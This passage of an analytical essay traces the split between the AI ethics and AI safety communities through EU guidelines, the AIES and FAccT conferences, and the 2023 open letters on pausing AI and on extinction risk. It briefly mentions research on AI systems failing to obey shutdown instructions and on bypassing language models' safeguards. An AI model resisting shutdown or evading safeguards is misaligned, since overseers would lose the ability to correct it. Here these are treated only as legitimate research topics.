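Smuha gives the fullest defence of the result. The guidelines were voluntary, so the companies that would apply them needed to take part in writing them. Consensus also meant that no group could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed, including Metzinger.

The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The guidelines' first page says that members don't necessarily agree with every statement, and someone can sign a flawed text because the alternative is no text. This seems to have been Metzinger's view. Häggström quotes him calling the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but still the best in the world on the subject.

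The argument about voluntary use is stronger, but it applies mainly to the practical guidance. Guidance on testing systems for bias works only if companies choose to follow it. A ban doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill, so the members who wanted red lines could reasonably have addressed them to legislators.

Smuha's best point is that the group did address legislators two months later, in its policy recommendations of June 2019. The group asked the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and suggested mandatory checks, some of them before use, on systems that could significantly affect people's lives. On this view, the guidelines only postponed the argument about law to the document where it belonged. Pachl, who shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, later called the section on regulation "rather watered-down".

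Texts like these are also easy to cite for opposite purposes. When the group finished in July 2020, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE announced in *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) that the experts had found Europeans "well protected from potential harm or discrimination". Three months earlier, Metzinger and another member of the group had argued in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

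### What returned in the AI Act

Metzinger had already written that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw red lines, in an extract that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. That Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024 with a list of prohibited practices.

| Metzinger's example | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
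|---|---|---|
| Identification by facial recognition | "Strong concerns" unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Bans remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| Scoring citizens | A danger to freedom and autonomy, especially when disproportionate | Bans social scoring |
| AI in disguise | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Requires disclosure |
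| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a common legal position | Excludes military uses |

The AI Act thus bans two of the four examples, at least in part. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reported that more than 20 organisations wanted better protection from biometric systems than the law seemed likely to give. Statewatch's *EU human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines* explains that the Act also prohibits practices outside Metzinger's four examples, including some predictive policing and emotion recognition.

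It is hard to say how much the expert group contributed to this. It may have helped keep the subjects on the Commission's agenda by retaining them in a list of concerns and then asking for binding rules on them. But campaigners were also lobbying for bans directly, and facial recognition and social scoring were already well-known controversies. The Commission was also selective about the rest of the group's work. EUobserver found that the Commission's proposal used only five of the guidelines' seven requirements, because the Commission considered environmental and social well-being too vague for a law.

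Companies could still lobby against a ban, but they could no longer block it by threatening to walk out.

None of the Act's prohibitions is about conscious or self-improving AI. The Act instead addresses the safety community's concerns by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Legislators added these requirements after ChatGPT had made it hard to dismiss such models as science fiction.

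### Whether companies favoured either community

The final guidelines dealt much more with AI ethics than with AI safety. Their seven requirements include privacy, transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. The requirement on "technical robustness and safety" covers topics such as cyberattacks, accuracy and backup plans, and has little to do with AI that escapes human control.

The guidelines covered the ethics campaigners' subjects but left out their strongest remedy, which was to stop a technology from being built. Green (2021) complains in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that the ethics promoted by technology companies is about how to build a technology and rarely about whether to build it. This description fits the guidelines quite well, since they contain plenty of advice on building a facial-recognition system responsibly but no instruction to stop building one.

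Smuha's account of the dividing lines gives no sign that the industry members defended the passage on advanced AI as a group, although they could easily have done so if companies generally preferred AI safety because it distracts from present harms. They were also unwilling to accept the most costly demand of AI ethics, even if they preferred it to AI safety. The simplest reading is that they protected their freedom to sell products, and that the disagreement over advanced AI was mostly between other people, or at least did not divide industry members from the rest.

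This test is limited because it depends on which companies took part. Airbus, BMW and Zalando were not trying to build general AI, so a passage about it would not have harmed them. Companies that hoped to build it might have had more reason to push for stronger or weaker wording.

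## The AI, Ethics, and Society conference and the rewards of publishing elsewhere

The European Commission chose the members of its expert group, but academic conferences have less control over who takes part, because anyone can submit a paper and the programme depends heavily on who does. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) has met every year since 2018. Its founders invited both communities, so it is a good test of whether the rewards of publishing can draw a forum toward one of them. AIES drifted toward AI ethics, but only moderately. The clearest shift came in the call for papers for the 2020 meeting, and some safety topics had returned by 2026.

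### The founding mix

The *Program Guide* (2018) for the first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), held in New Orleans, lists six sponsors. Two worked on existential risk: the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers in that field. The others were IBM Research, DeepMind's ethics unit, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. The Partnership on AI paid for a $1,000 best-paper prize, according to the conference's first call for papers.

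The conference opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The panel was probably less about AI safety than its title suggests. The organisers' description mentions value alignment (getting AI to act on human values), but also bias, regulation and lost jobs. None of the four panellists was known mainly for work on extinction risk. They included Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist whom FLI had funded to bring separate fields together.

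The next morning, a session on value alignment came directly before one on bias and fairness, and each had four papers. Only one of the alignment papers was clearly AI safety research. In it, Ryan Carey studied when a system that learns people's preferences might fail to obey an instruction to shut down. The other three were about choosing social norms, combining preferences with ethical principles, and robots that follow social norms as they move around.

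Later sessions included papers on AI accidents, the idea of an AI race, and AI strategy, all close to the safety community's interests. By a rough count of titles, about four of the 32 talks were on safety and about four were on bias. Much of the rest was about law, explanations, or how to build moral rules into machines. AIES therefore began with similarly small amounts of safety and fairness work, and any drift should be measured from there rather than from an even split between safety and ethics.

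The sessions ran one after another in the same room, so the audience could hear both groups. But each session ended with a 20-minute panel of its own authors, so the alignment authors mostly answered questions alongside each other, as did the bias authors.

Members of the safety community also helped choose the papers. The 44-member programme committee included Stuart Russell, Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Huw Price, who co-founded that centre, chaired the philosophy part of the programme. The committee also included ethicists such as Virginia Dignum and Shannon Vallor.

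### How the call for papers changed

The organisers publish a list of suggested topics each year. In the table, a topic counts as safety if it mentions value alignment, human-level AI, or the control or safety of AI systems. This definition is broad, because value alignment can also mean teaching a machine to be polite.

| Conference year | Topics listed | Safety topics | Share | Human-level AI listed? |
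|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 | 3 | 25% | Yes |
| 2019 | 13 | 3 | 23% | Yes |
| 2020 | 23 | 2 | 9% | No |
| 2022 | 24 | 3 | 13% | Yes |
| 2023 | 25 | 2 | 8% | No |
| 2025 | 16 | 2 | 13% | No |
| 2026 | 29 | 4 | 14% | No |

AIES's 2019 *Call for Papers* was, if anything, more favourable to safety than the first. The organisers renamed one topic "Value alignment and AI safety" and changed "Controlling AI" to "Meaningful human control of AI".

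The turn came a year later, when AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2020 dropped human-level AI and paired value alignment with "moral decision making" instead of safety. It mentioned "AI-hype" in the first sentence and added topics on vulnerable groups, environmental costs, resistance, and when to ban or tax AI. It kept a topic on control, safety and security, so safety's share of the topics fell mostly because the list grew longer. The organisers had made these changes before 4 November 2019, when papers were due.

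Later calls varied in which safety topics they mentioned. AIES's *Call for Papers* (2020), for the 2021 meeting, gives "existential risks posed by the development of AI systems" as one example of a suitable subject, but is otherwise mostly about social effects, law and ways to improve AI systems. AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2022 mentions human-level AI again, but none of that year's invited speakers seems to have talked about it. dblp's *AIES 2022*, an index of the proceedings, lists talks on the limits of fairness, automation in trucking, algorithmic audits, deceptive robots and trustworthy machines.

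The organisers again removed human-level AI from AIES's 2023 *Call for Papers*. The deadline was 15 March, a week before the letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the fight over that letter can't have caused the change.

Some of this movement probably reflects who was in charge. AIES appoints new programme chairs each year, and since 2021 it has drawn them from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy. Safety researchers can qualify as computer scientists or philosophers, but none of the chair positions is reserved for their field. Even if nobody objects to AI safety, chairs chosen this way may think of more topics about courts, labour markets and surveillance than about safety.

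### The same conference in 2025 and 2026

| Measure | 2018 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two existential-risk organisations, three companies or company units, one university | 2026: Google and IBM |
| Call topics | 3 of 12 on safety | 2025: 2 of 16; 2026: 4 of 29 |
| Sessions | Panel on superhuman intelligence; one of eight paper sessions on value alignment and one on bias | 2025: one of 11 sessions on alignment and three on bias, vulnerability or oppression; panels on regulation and teaching |
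| Programme committee | 44 people, including Russell, Krakovna and Avin | 2025: 690 people; 2026: open nominations |

The clearest change was in the sponsors. AIES (2026) names only Google and IBM on its home page. IBM was also a sponsor in 2018, and Google's parent company owns DeepMind, so the technology companies stayed while the two existential-risk organisations left. It is unclear when or why they left. FLI had already limited its own grants to AGI by the time AIES first met, so it may just have lost interest in a broad conference.

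Sponsorship money mainly affects who can afford to attend. In 2018 the organisers gave 20 of 65 student applicants free registration and travel grants. The 2026 organisers say in AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* that sponsors help them keep fees low and award student scholarships. Losing two safety sponsors would not have stopped anyone from submitting a safety paper.

The sessions changed more subtly. The alignment session in *The Program Guide* (2025) is titled "Alignment with Whom? AI, Lay Judgment, and Expertise". Its papers cover how to combine conflicting moral views, how to align language models with diverse values, whether such models can help interpret the law, and whether their guardrails match what experts want. Carey had asked in 2018 whether a machine would obey its operators, while the 2025 session was more about whose wishes it should follow. Safety researchers care about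 that question too, but it is closer to the traditional concerns of AI ethics. One of the two keynote speakers in 2025, Miriam Fernandez, spoke about technology-facilitated violence against women.

The committee grew so much that a few individuals now matter far less. Russell, Krakovna and Avin made up about 7% of the 2018 committee, and safety researchers would have needed about 47 places to make up the same share in 2025.

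But this doesn't look like a takeover by outsiders, because people who had helped build AIES from the start were still running it. Nicholas Mattei and Emanuelle Burton, two of the 2025 programme chairs, helped run the 2018 student programme. AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) lists two more people from the 2018 committee among the chairs, Dignum and the philosopher Matthew Liao.

The 2026 call also gives some reason to doubt that safety work has steadily declined at the conference. AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) invites work on "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems". Scalable oversight, a standard term in AI safety, means supervising AI whose work is too extensive or difficult for people to check directly. Dignum co-chaired that conference, despite having reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group over a passage on self-improving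 AI. But most of the call's topics are about law, labour, power and public institutions, and one is on "critique, resistance, and refusal".

So the conference did drift toward AI ethics. The drift is clearest in its sponsors and most prominent events, and weakest in its formal list of topics, which always included safety.

### What a paper is worth to its author

Researchers need publications that their employers will recognise, and which ones count depends on the field. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, notes that computer scientists often prefer to publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. Many philosophers, lawyers and economists need journal articles instead. A full paper in a conference's permanent proceedings, known as an archival paper, can prevent them from publishing the same work in a journal later.

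The AIES organisers dealt with this problem from the beginning. Authors can present a full paper but publish only a one-page abstract in the proceedings, then submit the full paper to a journal. The 2026 organisers still offered this option.

AIES became less accommodating to people who publish at other conferences. Through 2020, authors could submit work that had already appeared elsewhere, as long as AIES printed only the abstract. From 2021, the organisers barred papers that another archival conference or journal had already published or accepted, so researchers had to choose between presenting a paper at AIES and publishing it at a leading machine-learning conference.

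Attending AIES also became less convenient for technical researchers. The first three meetings took place alongside AAAI's main AI conference, so researchers could attend both on one trip. AIES met separately from 2021, first online and then in cities such as Oxford, Madrid and Malmö.

These changes affected technical work on fairness as much as technical work on safety, but safety would probably lose more because a larger share of its research is technical. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. *Four Years of FAccT* classified 61% of papers at FAccT, the fairness conference, as science or engineering.

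A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each community writes 100 papers a year that would suit AIES, and 94 of the safety papers and 60 of the ethics papers are technical. At first, authors submit 30% of the technical papers and 80% of the others to AIES. Then the rules change, and they submit only 10% of the technical papers.

- Before the change, AIES gets 33 safety papers (0.3 × 94 + 0.8 × 6) and 50 ethics papers (0.3 × 60 + 0.8 × 40), so safety makes up 40% of the total.
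- After the change, it gets 14 safety papers (0.1 × 94 + 0.8 × 6) and 38 ethics papers (0.1 × 60 + 0.8 × 40), so safety makes up 27%.

Safety's share falls by about a third even though reviewers treat both communities equally and nobody has become hostile. The real percentages are unknown, and the 94% and 61% figures measure somewhat different things, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

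The main weakness of this explanation is its timing. The organisers turned away from human-level AI in 2019, before they changed the publication rules or separated from AAAI. Publishing rewards may have kept safety small at AIES after that, but these two changes can't have started the drift.

A different change in rewards fits the dates better. Safety research grew quickly at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, mostly large technical ones. In 2018, a researcher with a paper on shutdown instructions might have had few good places to send it. As machine-learning conferences accepted more of this work, safety researchers had less reason to submit to AIES. This can't explain the 2020 call either, but it could explain why they didn't come back in large numbers when human-level AI returned to the list in 2022.

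### Prestige, preprints and forum posts

It seems fairly clear that technical researchers get more credit for a paper at a top machine-learning conference than for one at AIES, but most of the evidence is indirect. Wang counted company sponsors at 172 leading computer science conferences from 2000 to 2024. Sponsorship grew enormously in machine learning and computer vision between 2015 and 2024. One vision conference had more than 100 company sponsors in 2017, while AIES had two in 2026.

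Sponsorship is a better measure of how many employers will attend a conference than of its scholarly quality, since companies pay to be where their interests are. Wang notes that companies also use machine-learning conferences to recruit, so a doctoral student who wants a job at an AI company has a good reason to favour them. This applies to many safety researchers, because AI companies employ a lot of them.

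AIES is not easy to get into, so it probably isn't losing people because a paper there looks too cheap. It accepted between 29% and 38% of submissions every year from 2018 to 2025. (The 2025 chairs called that year's selection the most competitive to date, but their own figures give a rate of 32%, against 29% in 2023.)

Other safety researchers may not need a conference, because they can get comments within days if their colleagues read preprints and web forums. An author who submitted to AIES at the 2025 deadline waited almost two months for a decision and five months for the conference. A new model can make an experiment out of date in that time.

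This habit shows in how researchers gather safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had no peer-reviewed safety conference to draw on, so they had to look to labs and individual researchers for much of their collection.

The AIES organisers welcome work already available as a preprint and accept extended versions of workshop papers, according to their 2025 *Call for Papers*. A safety researcher could therefore post a paper online and still submit it to AIES. If few do, it is probably because they expect little extra benefit from publishing in the proceedings.

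### Whether reviewers kept safety papers out

Reviewers may also prefer the methods they were trained in. In the 2020 call, the AIES organisers said they expected "critical, empirical, philosophical, aesthetic, case study, ethnographic, discourse or text analysis" papers. "Empirical" could cover an experiment on a machine-learning model, but someone who proves theorems about shutdown incentives might reasonably have thought the call was not meant for them. The 2026 organisers explicitly welcome technical work.

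For 2026 the organisers let people nominate themselves or colleagues as reviewers, and advertised this on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR, *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*). If most volunteers come from lists like that one, the committee will know more about social research than about training models. But the organisers may well have advertised in technical communities too.

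None of this shows that reviewers rejected good safety papers. Finding out would require comparing acceptance rates by subject, but AIES gives only the total. For 2025, for example, it reports accepting 238 of 748 papers. Suppose 20 of the accepted papers were on AI safety. If only 25 safety papers had been submitted, the high acceptance rate would suggest that safety researchers were choosing to publish elsewhere. If 200 had been submitted, the low rate would suggest that AIES was turning them away.

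A survey in *Four Years of FAccT* gives some evidence that reviewing across disciplines is difficult. Respondents rated the effect of reviewers' varied backgrounds on the quality of peer review at 3.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for how well FAccT exposed people to ideas from other disciplines. Some respondents wanted separate tracks and reviewers for each kind of expertise, while another warned that this would create silos. AIES faces the same choice. Separate tracks might help safety authors get competent reviews, but they might also make it easier for everyone else to ignore their work.

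### FAccT, a conference with one community

FAccT is a useful comparison because fairness researchers built it for themselves, with some early help from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. *Four Years of FAccT* examined all 224 papers and abstracts in its proceedings from 2018 to 2021. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. "Long-term impact" was a topic in 17%, but the most common subject in that category was trust and disinformation, not AI safety.

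FAccT changed in some of the same ways as AIES. The share of work on law, social science and ethics grew over the four years, and accountability became more prominent each year. FAccT had no group of safety researchers to push out, so hostility to AI safety can't explain the changes there. The change at AIES in 2020 may have been part of the same shift in AI ethics, from mathematical definitions of fairness toward institutions and power. In that case, safety became less prominent at AIES partly because its work was mostly technical, and the organisers' views on extinction may have mattered less.

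The study also surveyed FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, and some of their answers support the idea that researchers publish where their work is rewarded. Respondents gave philosophy, history and culture relatively low scores for intellectual merit at FAccT, which the study suggests may be because philosophers have better places to publish. Respondents also worried that FAccT could isolate people who work on values from the technical mainstream, and that being associated with it might be risky for junior researchers. An ethics conference can apparently lose ethicists to venues that reward their work more, just as AIES might lose safety researchers.

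These opinions come from only 60 of the 918 people who were sent the survey (6.5%), and those with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. None of the 54 who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian. This suggests that people outside a fairly narrow range of views might feel out of place, though it isn't evidence about AI safety.

By 2022, some ethics researchers regarded AIES as theirs too. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 papers from FAccT and AIES, which they called the two most prominent AI ethics venues. They gave "threats from super-intelligence" as an example of the hypothetical questions that abstract ethics can lead to, and warned that such abstraction could come at the expense of people AI already harms. A safety researcher who read this would probably not consider AIES a natural venue for their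 work, regardless of its call for papers.

But Birhane and colleagues found that papers at both conferences, AIES included, often had good intentions but gave only shallow attention to marginalised groups. AIES could therefore lose much of its safety side and still disappoint a large part of the ethics community.

### Company sponsors

Large technology companies paid for both conferences, so corporate money is another possible cause. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of AI ethics with tobacco companies' funding of health research. They found that Google had sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and that Microsoft and Facebook had each sponsored it in two of them.

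Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money biases research whatever the donor intends, and that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. They do not claim that the companies were trying to corrupt anyone. Their argument is plausible, and they cite evidence from other fields, but a list of sponsors can't show which papers FAccT would have published without them. Company money is also normal in computer science, since 168 of the 172 conferences that Wang studied had company sponsors at some point. Abdalla and Abdalla would probably answer that the problem is how normal this funding has become.

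FAccT's organisers turned Google away as a sponsor in 2021, after the company parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two senior members of its ethical AI team. Gebru said Google fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it, while Google said she had resigned. Google then fired Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct.

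Times Higher Education reported that FAccT then suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, said they would "pause the sponsorship relationship while we revisit our sponsorship policy for next year". After that, the conference could consider Google on the same terms as any other company. The conference was online that year, so it probably needed the money less.

The dispute was between a company and researchers who study present harms, and it did not concern extinction. It shows that FAccT's largest sponsors did not fully control the conference. But respondents to the later survey still worried about industry researchers holding key positions there, and one called for stricter funding disclosures.

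Company sponsorship doesn't explain the drift at AIES very well. IBM was involved at the beginning and in 2026, and the programme became more critical of companies in between. AIES published Abdalla and Abdalla's paper, which lists IBM among large technology companies. The first discussion session in 2025 included a guide to resistance for technology workers, written by Mohamed Abdalla, and a paper on rescuing AI policy from "capitalist capture". Dignum and Petter Ericson, who co-wrote the policy paper, chaired the 2026 conference, which Google and IBM sponsored.

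### Papers that cross over

Safety work still appears at the ethics conferences. In 2025 AIES had posters on analysing incidents involving AI agents, on bypassing language models' safeguards to produce health misinformation, and on a system for reporting harm caused by AI. Much of this would interest safety researchers, though it is mostly about systems already in use.

Silva and Oduro found that safety papers were no rarer at ethics conferences than at technical ones, which limits how much drift one can claim. Judging by titles, about one talk in eight in the first AIES programme was on safety, a higher share than the roughly 4% they found. But the AIES count includes papers on policy and strategy that Silva and Oduro might have classified differently.

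Ethics researchers also publish at the large machine-learning conferences. *Four Years of FAccT* identified groups of papers that often cite each other. Two of the groups were on fairness in machine learning and on bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words), and the most-cited paper in each came from the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Abdalla and Abdalla found a series of workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS between 2015 and 2019, nearly all with at least one organiser who had worked for a large technology company.

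More than a thousand ethics papers probably appeared at technical conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers that matched only their ethics keywords at twelve conferences in those years, while the three ethics conferences in Silva and Oduro's study published 1,708 papers of any kind. The estimate is rough because the two studies may have chosen slightly different ethics conferences.

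The prestige of machine-learning conferences therefore draws technical researchers in both communities away from AIES, so it can't by itself explain why AIES ended up closer to one of them. The communities differ in who remains. A sociologist who interviews benefit claimants, or a lawyer who studies liability, has little chance of being accepted at those conferences and good reason to submit to AIES. AI safety has some such researchers, especially in governance, but far fewer.

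## The public letters of 2023 and the politics of extinction risk

Soon after the 2023 deadline for AIES papers, the argument between the two communities reached newspapers and legislatures. In March, an FLI open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and four researchers whose work it cited rejected it within days. In May, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. By late 2026, US officials were attacking people who worry about extinction as political enemies, while some of those people's critics in AI ethics were signing a statement with them.

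### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute [FLI], 2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments step in if the labs refused. An FLI newsletter issue with the same title (Akhil, 2023) lists Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the first signers. FLI later counted 31,810 signatures.

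Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Other signers saw it only when FLI asked for their support. Someone shared the embargoed text early, and false names got onto the list of signers before FLI improved its checks.

FLI seems to have wanted support from both communities. The letter warns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's book on superintelligence and "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper on the risks of large language models that Gebru had refused to retract before leaving Google. The footnote also cites a 2022 AIES paper on how current AI might contribute to existential risk. But the letter doesn't mention discrimination, the subject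 that many of the people it cites knew best.

### The reply from the researchers it cited

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to FLI's letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of the letter's recommendations but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. The statement has more in common with the letter than its tone suggests.

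| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, which the authors had proposed in 2021 |
| Companies' responsibility | Liability for harm caused by AI | Builders accountable for what their systems produce |
| Openness | Outside audits and tracking of large computing facilities | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not them, and not academics who depend on their money; affected people should have a say |
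| Main danger | Powerful systems that nobody can control | Companies that exploit workers, take data and concentrate power |

Gebru and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that FLI's letter addressed none of the current harms from AI. They gave synthetic media as an example, but FLI had warned about machine-made propaganda and proposed watermarks. They were right that the letter left out exploited workers and the use of other people's data.

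Their best argument was that people who talk about AI as a mind with its own intentions may blame the system for harm and forget the company that built and sold it. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, for example, it is more useful to ask why the company released it without better tests than to ask what the chatbot "wanted." The four also rejected the idea that society could choose only how fast to develop AI, since companies were choosing what to build based on profit.

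A footnote in FLI's letter made things worse by listing eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. Gebru and colleagues pointed out that eugenics had done real harm and was still doing so. This fitted their complaint that FLI treated harm as something in the future.

Mitchell, another of the four, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The Reuters article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

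FLI published its FAQs on the same day as the reply. In them, FLI called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and said it was possible to work on both present and future harms. This was much closer to a joint position than the letter had been, but by then FLI was answering critics, and many of the people whose support it needed had already taken sides.

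### The one-sentence statement and the companies

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach and left nearly everything people might dispute out of its statement. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it on 30 May, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also signed.

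Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said at the time that bias and misinformation were also urgent and that societies could manage several risks at once. The one-sentence statement people signed didn't include that qualification. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued against the statement, and Human Rights Watch said scientists should concentrate on known risks.

The company signatures attracted particular suspicion. A commentary in Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that warning about a hypothetical danger costs a company less than dealing with the harm its products do now. A stronger version of the charge is that companies were steering regulation. If legislators believe that AI is extraordinarily dangerous, they may turn to the companies for advice and adopt a licensing system that only large firms can afford. That would delay rules on bias, copyright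 or working conditions.

This can't explain the whole list, which included over 100 professors of AI, but it does fit how company leaders treated a later, more demanding text. In October 2025 FLI organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 15 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, did sign. Executives were therefore more willing to acknowledge the risk than to accept a ban on what they were building. By September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk had endorsed finding ways to slow frontier development, which goes further than the 2023 sentence but still leaves the terms open.

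### How the disagreement became a matter of camps

Both communities wanted the attention of the same journalists and legislators. Within weeks of the CAIS statement, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, notes that a Washington Post article a week later quoted critics who thought claims about extinction sounded "closer to a religion than research". By then people were discussing extinction risk in the White House and Downing Street.

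Britain's House of Lords sided with the critics, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe. The article also objects that the parties presenting extinction as the most important risk are wealthy and in the global North, while misinformation already does damage in countries such as Kenya.

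Funding for policy staff added to the distrust. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Outside groups have long paid for scientists to work in Congress, but an ethics researcher who wanted a hearing on biased hiring software could reasonably worry that a funder focused on catastrophic risk was helping to choose the advisers.

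In their sharpest criticism, Gebru and colleagues called longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a top moral priority, a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. They connected FLI with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a wider group of beliefs, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they think drive both the development and the fear of advanced AI.

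The objection is strong against some arguments for safety work. Suppose ten trillion people might live in the future, and a project would cut the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. In expectation, it would save ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Almost nothing a government could do for living people would do as much good by this calculation, which depends on numbers nobody can check.

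But someone can worry about extinction without any of this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. For eight billion living people, that is an expected 400 million deaths. A critic can dispute the 5%, which is an opinion rather than a measurement, but the argument doesn't depend on people not yet born. Ideology may explain why some people took up the subject early, but that doesn't determine whether they are right.

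Safety advocates in turn accused their critics of denying what AI could do. Gebru and colleagues put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks and described "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. FLI answered that AI already matched people at a wide range of tasks, that nothing known prevented further progress, and that if it was right, the consequences would be profound. AI has advanced so much since that FLI's forecast has held up much better than the critics' scepticism. But the critics' point about responsibility still holds, because a company should answer for a powerful system at least as much as for a weak one.

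### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Studies 1 and 3 surveyed Americans, and Study 2 was split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the different risks.

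| Effect of the extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

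The two figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The headlines therefore made people more worried about catastrophe and, in one study, about immediate harm too.

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction claim. Participants who read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The result narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and did not reappear in the larger third study. It is weak evidence, but it means that not every result went against the claim. Across the groups, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

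*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post adds that Hoes had described extinction fears as "sci-fi doom", so any bias probably ran against the finding. That is a fair reason to trust the result, but the conclusion is too broad. The experiments show that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses soon afterwards. Critics were also worried about editors' space, research grants and legislators' time. These are limited, so a senator who cares equally about both subjects can still hold the one available hearing on extinction.

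Participants also ranked the risks, which would test competition for attention more closely because a ranking forces people to put one risk above another. But the main results Hoes and Gilardi report are ratings, which let people say they are very worried about every risk.

### The attacks of September 2026

The ethics researchers who attacked longtermism in 2023 wanted more regulation of AI companies, whereas the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in 2026 because the administration wanted less regulation.

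The immediate trigger was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left because he thought the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts about it drew more than 173 million views. Company leaders then called for a slower pace.

Donald Trump responded within a week. He put fears of an AI takeover in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of well-funded groups. He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks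 paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

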